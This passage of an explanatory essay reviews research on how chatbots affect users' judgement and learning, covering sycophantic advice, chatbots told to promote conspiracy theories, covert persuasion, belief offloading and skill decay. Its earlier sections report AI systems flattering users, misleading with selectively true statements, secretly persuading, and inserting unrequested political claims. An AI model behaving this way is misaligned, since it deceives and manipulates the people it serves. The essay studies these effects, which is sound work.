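*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from 11 models with advice from people. On average, the models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. The comparison included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's community had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all 2,000, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

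In one of the study's three experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They still thought its replies were better and trusted it more.

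A 2025 version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues adds a possible explanation. The sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. A user who checked its reply for false statements might find none, because the problem was what it left out.

In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, the researcher Ben Tappin objects that the study does not show what would have happened without the chatbot. In one of its experiments, the researchers told the non-sycophantic chatbot to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few people would otherwise have turned to an adviser like that. The human advice used for comparison came from strangers on Reddit and from advice columnists, but most people probably confide in friends or family, who may take their side as readily as a sycophantic chatbot does.

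Despite this objection, the experiments still support the finding that agreement changes how people judge themselves, but they cannot show whether someone with a grievance should avoid chatbots. That depends on the alternative, as it did for the tenant with access to a lawyer. A friend who knows the sister might remember something the user left out, whereas the chatbot usually has only the user's side of the story.

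### Misleading people with true statements

In disputes about politics and public events, a chatbot can mislead people by choosing which facts to mention. Suppose a resident asks whether a new bypass has been good for the town. The chatbot replies that traffic in the centre has fallen, journeys are faster and two shops have opened. All of this is true, but the chatbot has left out that five other shops have closed, so the resident could check every sentence and still reach the wrong conclusion.

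In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) report four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot. The researchers had told the chatbot to argue either for or against the theory. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers fact-checked the theories themselves and judged about 91% of them false.

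The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief after arguments for the theory | Change in belief after arguments against it | False claims when arguing for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Standard, with instructions to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% |

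When the chatbot was allowed to lie, it promoted the theories about as well as it debunked them, and participants thought the promoting version gave them more new information and stronger arguments than the debunking version. Instructing the chatbot to be accurate barely changed the effect of debunking but reduced the effect of promotion by about two thirds, partly because the chatbot sometimes ended up arguing against the theory.

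Even in the quarter of conversations where the chatbot's claims were most accurate, belief in the theory rose by about 5 points in the third experiment and about 11 points in the first two. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. As with the draft reply about ibuprofen, users can notice paltering only if they know what was left out.

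The fourth experiment tested newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to promote a theory. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. Users therefore depend heavily on developers' decisions, which they cannot see from the text of an answer.

After the conversations promoting false claims, a second chatbot conversation rebutted those claims, and belief in them fell below its starting level. But everyone received this correction immediately. Someone misled at home would first have to suspect that something was wrong.

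### How much persuasion reaches users

Experiments like these show how persuasive a chatbot can be in a long conversation about a disputed subject. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments, with 19,145 participants, in which leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But people can choose not to discuss politics with a chatbot, and most chatbot conversations are about something else.

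Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied more ordinary use. They built a chatbot service and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some of the voters used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was to do so briefly, and only where it fit naturally, such as after a question about jobs or personal finances. The others used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

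The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, a change not distinguishable from zero. There was a small effect on a more sensitive three-question scale. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points.

One reason is that the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations in the covert group, and 40% of that group never encountered it. This rate was low even though the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics after the first five weeks to create more openings. When the chatbot did raise basic income, the sentences naming it came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group. Participants whose usual topics gave the chatbot more openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

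The comparison may overstate the gap, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some covert messages were weeks old when their effect was measured. Among people who had an opening for the message in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was about three times as large as in the whole group, but still less than a third of the open conversation's. The researchers also chose a subject on which opinions should be easy to change, and the participants knew they were in a study. A company that trained its model to persuade, rather than only instructing it to, might have a larger effect.

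The results are fairly reassuring for someone practising epistemic safeguarding, but mostly not because of the strategy. A user who asks only about household budgeting, a subject they know well, could still receive a remark about basic income. People in the covert group rated the chatbot as more biased by about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale and were slightly less willing to keep using it. Such a small difference suggests that most of them noticed little or nothing.

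Chatbots may also be better at weakening political views than at strengthening them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations about housing, immigration and economic policy could make people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days. Conversations meant to strengthen those views had no such effect. In the number puzzle, agreement made people surer of guesses they had only just formed. That result may not carry over to long-held political opinions, where confidence may have less room to grow.

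### Beliefs that outlast the conversation

A belief that someone takes from a chatbot can later become part of what they think they know. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt call this belief offloading in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), and define it as using an outside resource, deliberately or not, to form, maintain or revise a belief. It is a special case of cognitive offloading, the use of tools to reduce mental effort. Saving a phone number is ordinary cognitive offloading, because it doesn't commit the person saving it to any view of the world.

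Their definition requires that the person adopts the belief at least partly because of how the AI system presented it, reasons from it or acts on it, and continues to be guided by it after the conversation. In one of their examples, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket. The newcomer keeps shopping there and gradually starts to identify with a "posh" group, although they might have chosen a cheaper shop based on their own values.

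The paper is theoretical and does not measure how often this happens, but it points to a gap in epistemic safeguarding. Suppose a history student accepts a chatbot's mistaken account of why a Hanseatic town declined, uses it in an essay, and forgets where it came from. A year later, the student thinks they know the town's history and asks a chatbot about it again. If the chatbot makes the same mistake, the answer will match what the student remembers and pass the student's check. Noting where a belief came from would help, though few people do this for everything they learn.

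### AI text that nobody asked for

Epistemic safeguarding limits what people ask a chatbot, but they also encounter AI output without asking for it. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Someone who had decided never to rely on chatbots for politics would still have seen these claims. They were at least easy to notice, unlike a small change of emphasis.

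Search engines now often put an AI-written summary above their results, so somebody who avoids chatbots for medical questions may look up a drug's side effects and read the summary first. Tappin mentions data showing that people click through to source websites less when a summary is present. A search that used to lead to an independent source can therefore end with the kind of text the user had decided not to rely on. The user can still follow the strategy by applying the same limit to AI text wherever it appears and opening the source instead, but this is harder than not opening a chatbot because it takes effort with every search.

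AI-written text from other people is harder to avoid, because the reader may not know that a chatbot wrote it. Even knowing may not help much. Hedrih's *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans. Messages about public policies were equally persuasive whether they were labeled as written by an AI system or by a human expert, and most participants believed the labels. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found that flattering advice affected people about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a person.

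A reader also tends to judge a message by its sender. If a colleague who is good at tax law sends a paragraph about pensions, the reader will probably assume the colleague stands behind it. But the colleague may have pasted it from a chatbot after a quick look, or checked every line. The reader can find out by asking how the colleague knows, which is a reasonable question no matter who wrote the paragraph.

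## What the strategy costs learners, and what it spares them

People can say how they know something only after they have learned it, so epistemic safeguarding rules out the chatbot while they are still learning, when they most need explanations. A student who follows the rule strictly can use a chatbot to revise last year's chemistry but not to start this year's. But the rule also keeps the student from handing over the work that would teach them the subject.

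The experiments below show what happens when people use a chatbot for material they are still learning, which the strategy forbids. None of them assigned students to follow the strategy, and Sivenas did not measure what the Greek students learned.

### A student starting calculus

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky gave the name "zone of proximal development" to the gap between what learners can do alone and what they can do with help from a teacher or a more capable classmate. He thought teaching should aim at this gap.

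A student in her first week of calculus may know how to find the slope of a straight line but not yet see why the curve *y* = *x*² has a slope of 6 at *x* = 3. She would understand it after a few minutes of explanation, so it is in her zone of proximal development. Proving the theorems behind calculus is beyond her for now, even with a good teacher. A chatbot could explain the slope of the curve at nine in the evening, when her teacher can't. If she treats calculus as an unfamiliar subject and so doesn't ask the chatbot, she has to rely on her textbook or wait for the next lesson.

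Although calculus is unfamiliar to her and she started it only on Monday, she can check some of the chatbot's answers with a calculator. Suppose it tells her that the slope of *x*² is always 2*x*, which gives 6 at *x* = 3. Between 3 and 3.01, the curve rises from 9 to 9.0601, a slope of 6.01, and a smaller step brings the result closer to 6. Suppose the chatbot then makes a common beginner's mistake and gives the slope of *x*² × *x*³ as 2*x* × 3*x*², or 6*x*³, which is 6 at *x* = 1. She can write *x*² × *x*³ as *x*⁵ and calculate its slope between 1 and 1.001, which is about 5.01, so she can tell that the chatbot's answer is wrong.

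General claims are harder for her to check. If the chatbot tells her that every curve without a break has a slope at every point, she may try this on *x*² and *x*³, find that it works and copy it into her notes. But the claim is false, because the graph of |*x*| (the size of *x*, ignoring its sign) is a V with a slope of −1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right, so it has no single slope at zero. She would have to think of an example like this to catch the mistake, and a beginner probably wouldn't.

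If she doesn't use the chatbot for any calculus, she avoids the false claim about curves, but she also loses the explanation of slopes and several answers she could have tested herself.

### Handing over the work

Some help leaves a learner worse off even when every answer is right. *A Preliminary Set of Principles to Support Learning*, which is about science teaching, starts from the view that learners have to construct knowledge themselves and that AI makes it easy to skip that effort. If the calculus student asks for the solution to every exercise, she may hand in perfect homework and still be unable to find a slope.

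The largest classroom experiment on this took place at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for nearly a thousand students over four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic the class had already covered, and the students practised on set problems and then took a closed-book exam on very similar ones. Some classes practised with only their notes and textbook. Others also had a GPT-4 chatbot, either one that worked much like ChatGPT or one instructed to give hints and never the full solution.

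| Help during practice | Average practice score | Average exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28% | 32% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 65% | 32% |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% in relative terms and lowered exam scores by 17%. The hints more than doubled practice scores but made almost no difference to exam scores.

Copying seems to have done more harm than the chatbot's mistakes. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that the ordinary chatbot was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times. Students did worse on practice problems where the chatbot tended to use a faulty method, but not clearly worse on the matching exam problems. Arithmetic errors hurt practice scores about as much as faulty methods did, even though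 high school students should find arithmetic errors much easier to spot. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students were simply copying.

This complicates the case for epistemic safeguarding. These students were familiar with arithmetic, but this gave them little protection because they were not using what they knew to check the answers.

The strategy might not have protected every student who followed it. Exam scores of around 32% suggest that most students did not know the topics well enough to check an answer, so a student who followed the strategy strictly would have practised from the textbook and avoided the loss. But a student who counted a topic as familiar because the teacher had already covered it would have used the chatbot, and could easily have copied from it like the others.

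Current models would get nearly all of these problems right. This weakens the original reason for the strategy in school mathematics, since there are far fewer errors to miss. But students who copy answers still skip the practice, even when the answers are right.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar loss among working programmers. They recruited 52 people who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library that lets a program do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half had an AI assistant that could write the full, correct code. They all then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average and had not finished the tasks significantly faster.

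The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which was probably good practice. Those with the assistant ended up less able to find faults, a skill they would need to check its code.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the participants who had the assistant into six groups by how they used it.

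| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
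| Repeatedly had it find and fix faults | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener or better programmers. Everyone was also told to finish as fast as they could for a flat fee of $150, which gave them little reason to learn.

The result of following the strategy depends on how a person divides up their subjects. A programmer who treated Trio as a separate, unfamiliar subject would have worked without the assistant and probably learned more than one who treated all of Python as familiar and so used the assistant.

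Bastos and Ribeiro's interviews with junior developers in Brazil come closest to showing how the strategy affects learning, because most of the developers decided whether to use AI based on whether they could check the result. Most still said that learning with AI tended to be shallower than learning by reading and by trial and error. In 12 of the 13 interviews, developers also said they no longer asked senior colleagues how to write a piece of code or which library to use. These are the developers' own impressions, and their learning was not tested, but they suggest that being able to check an answer does not make up for skipping the work of finding it.

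### When a chatbot helps beginners

Other experiments support the opposite side of the dilemma. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. The students got only 30% of the questions right on a first test. About half of them could use any chatbot they liked, including a ChatGPT account already open on the screen, and the rest could use only ordinary websites and other traditional sources. Neither group could use AI during the tests.

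Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test straight afterwards than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though chance could more easily explain a gap of that size (*p* = 0.068). Some students cheated in the first test, more often in the AI group, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for about a fifth of the immediate gain. The researchers found no cheating in the second test.

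This is the most direct evidence against a strict limit for learners. The topics were new to the students, and the chatbot was ordinary. A student who followed the strategy would not have used it and would probably have learned a little less. However, the conditions were favourable. The topics are well documented, so the chatbot was unlikely to make many mistakes, and every student had a link to a short introductory text.

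The way people used the chatbot again seems to have mattered. Most users mainly asked it to explain things, and their advantage on the test largely lasted the week. Those who had it do the work for them handed in first-session essays that scored 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI, enough to move an average student to about the 93rd percentile. That advantage was gone when they wrote another essay without AI a week later. But judging by the paper's percentages, this group had only about seven members, and nobody had assigned them to work that way.

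A chatbot built for teaching may do better still. Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with active-learning classes, in which students work on problems instead of just listening, in a university physics course. Each student learned one topic each way. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) describes the result as a higher immediate gain with the tutor. Students who strictly followed the strategy would have missed this benefit if the physics was new to them. But the researchers had designed the tutor carefully for the course, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary chatbots used at home.

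Contractor and Reyes also averaged the results of 14 other studies and found that AI raised test scores by 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 58th percentile. Many of these studies used specially adapted chatbots or compared AI with another kind of help. The average also hides losses like the one in Turkey.

The studies' results differ partly because their participants had different reasons to use the chatbot. Shen and Tamkin's programmers were in a hurry. The Middlebury students had to stay for most of an hour, so they gained little by finishing early, and on average they used the time AI saved them to read and search more. A student at home can stop working instead. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), which analysed records from a commercial mathematics platform, links generative AI to less time spent on problems and less knowledge gained from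 them. Four of its authors work for the company that owns the platform.

*Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites a survey in which 54% of college students in science and technology used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers. How these habits affect learning across whole populations is unknown. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that experiments often find that people's work improves with AI while their ability without it stays flat or falls, but it does not take this as proof that AI is eroding learning at scale. The experiments that can measure learning are small, and usage records, which cover millions of people, do not show what those people learned.

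For learning, then, the evidence supports limiting what the chatbot does more than limiting the subjects it is used for. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools many earlier studies, found no significant difference in effects between disciplines. Epistemic safeguarding would let students have a chatbot write an essay on a topic they know, which teaches them little, but would stop them from asking it to explain an unfamiliar one.

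### How a familiar subject can shrink

The strategy depends on people staying able to check answers in the subjects they know. But it confines their chatbot use to those subjects, and skills can fade when a machine does the work. If a year of relying on a chatbot cut a user's detection rate from 80% to 50%, they would miss two and a half times as many errors and have no obvious way to notice.

Some evidence for this comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to point out possible growths. They looked only at examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in about 28% of these before the centres introduced the AI and about 22% afterwards.

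The drop is large enough to matter for patients, but it may have other explanations. The researchers compared two periods, and in the later one patients may have had fewer growths to find or doctors may have been busier. A comparison with similar centres that never adopted AI would have helped rule these out. The software marked images, so the result may not apply to people who use a chatbot to answer questions.

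For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues spent a year observing and interviewing 42 people at a North American hospital system that had begun to use AI to draft plans for radiation treatment of cancer. By the usual measures, planning was 15% faster and the plans were slightly better. After a few months, however, some of the staff began to worry. One senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting". He said he used to sense at once when something was wrong with a complex plan, but that this now happened less often.

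By the ninth month, at least three of the dosimetrists, the specialists who work out the details of each plan, said they had become slower at planning by hand. In a workshop, a couple of them took longer than they once had to make a plan without the AI. One who had usually drafted three or four plans by hand now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's.

Most of this evidence is self-reported. The researchers had not tested anyone's skill before the AI arrived, and the workshop exercise was informal. Repeated discussions about AI and their work may also have made participants more inclined to notice a decline. Still, they were experts using AI in their own field, which epistemic safeguarding would have allowed.

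A few of them found ways to stay in practice. One made at least one plan a week without the AI. Another ran a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted the AI's plan before seeing it, and the closest guess won a coffee. A chatbot user could likewise answer every tenth question alone. The bet is probably the better exercise, because it also makes people compare their judgement with the machine's.

The experiment with Trio points to a related problem. A subject may come to feel familiar even though the learner's knowledge of it never grows. A programmer who had the assistant write all the code finished the tasks, and might reasonably feel that they had worked with Trio. If they then counted Trio as familiar, they would be relying on the assistant in a subject where they had scored badly on finding faults.

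### Who loses most

People with more education can check answers in more subjects, so the same rule allows them to use a chatbot more. A doctor who studied statistics and reads history for pleasure could rely on one for medicine, statistics and history. Someone who left school at sixteen might be able to rely on one only for their job and a hobby or two, even if they would gain more from a patient explanation of percentages than the doctor would from help with a medical abstract.

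The doctor is also more likely to have other people to ask. In Bastani and colleagues' survey at the Turkish school, 62% of the students in the main sample had a private tutor. If a student with a tutor stops using a chatbot for new topics, the tutor can explain them instead. A classmate without a tutor has the teacher, the textbook and perhaps a parent.

People who know less miss the most errors, so the rule also protects them from more harm. Evidence on who gains from AI is mixed. In Turkey, both chatbots narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker students during practice but not in the exam. Contractor and Reyes cite one study in which adults with less education kept some of their gains when they later worked without AI. In another study they cite, an AI drafting tool improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones.

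*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. It examined a pattern in their practice records that might indicate how they were using AI. Users who showed the pattern more strongly gained skill more slowly, except for those linked to the teams of two elite contests. This is only a correlation. One possible explanation for the exception is that the contests select people who use AI to add to their practice rather than replace it.

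If stronger learners do tend to use AI in better ways, a rule that leaves them the most freedom will widen the gap between them and weaker learners, as will having no rule. Helping weaker learners use the chatbot well could do more for them than either. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* studied AI-supported mentoring for disadvantaged students, in which the AI was not allowed to give answers and focused on strategy and reflection. It concludes that AI constrained in this way can help students manage their own learning instead of managing it for them.

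### Relaxing the limit

The calculus student could read her textbook chapter before using the chatbot. She would then have an independent account to compare its answers with, and might notice a contradiction. The Middlebury students also had an introductory text, which may have helped them, but the experiment had no group without one. Reading first does not prevent copying. The Turkish students had just watched their teacher review the topic and solve examples, and the ordinary chatbot still lowered their exam scores.

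She could also ask only for hints. If she is stuck on the slope of *x*² × *x*³, the chatbot might suggest simplifying the expression first. She still has to do the work, and she can see whether the suggestion helps, so a bad hint will usually waste some time rather than give her a false belief.

The evidence for hints is fairly good. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) gave 274 people mathematics problems with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Only the people with ChatGPT's help learned significantly more than those with none, though the two kinds of help did not differ significantly. Contractor and Reyes describe a study in which people who asked a chatbot for hints later scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on unaided problems than people who asked for answers. Keener students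 may be more likely to ask for hints, which would explain part of that gap.

Contractor and Reyes also found six experiments in which researchers steered a random subset of learners towards using an AI tool to learn instead of to get answers. Later scores rose in four, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In one of the other two, students received written guidance on how to use the AI and pasted in fewer questions, but their exam scores did not improve.

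Students working alone will find hints harder to arrange than researchers do. The hint chatbot in the Turkish experiment had teachers' correct solutions to every problem and their list of common mistakes, and its instructions were to refuse requests for the full answer. An ordinary chatbot has no answer key, and a tired student can get the solution by asking for it.

A third possibility is for the student to widen the permitted subjects as she learns more, perhaps adding slopes of simple curves in October and the product rule in November. A test without the chatbot is a better guide to when she is ready than how confident she feels. The Turkish students who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less than the others, and those who had used the hint version thought they had done better in the exam when they hadn't. Because the strategy depends on spotting mistakes, the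 test should include some. She and a classmate could each copy out ten worked solutions, plant an error in a few of them and swap. If she finds nearly all of the errors, she can add the topic.

Somebody else can also check the answers. In a trial in British schools, reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors reviewed every message an AI mathematics tutor drafted before students saw it, and approved the vast majority unchanged. This allows students to learn new material from AI without catching its errors themselves, although the trial did not measure lasting effects on learning. Supervision may not add much to what students learn. In *Effectiveness and students’ perception of tutor-guided AI navigation in undergraduate medical education*, a study from Sri Lanka, median scores rose from 4 to 7 both with and without a tutor guiding students' use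 of AI. The guided group improved slightly more on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Supervision also requires a tutor, which the students who most need a chatbot's explanations often don't have.
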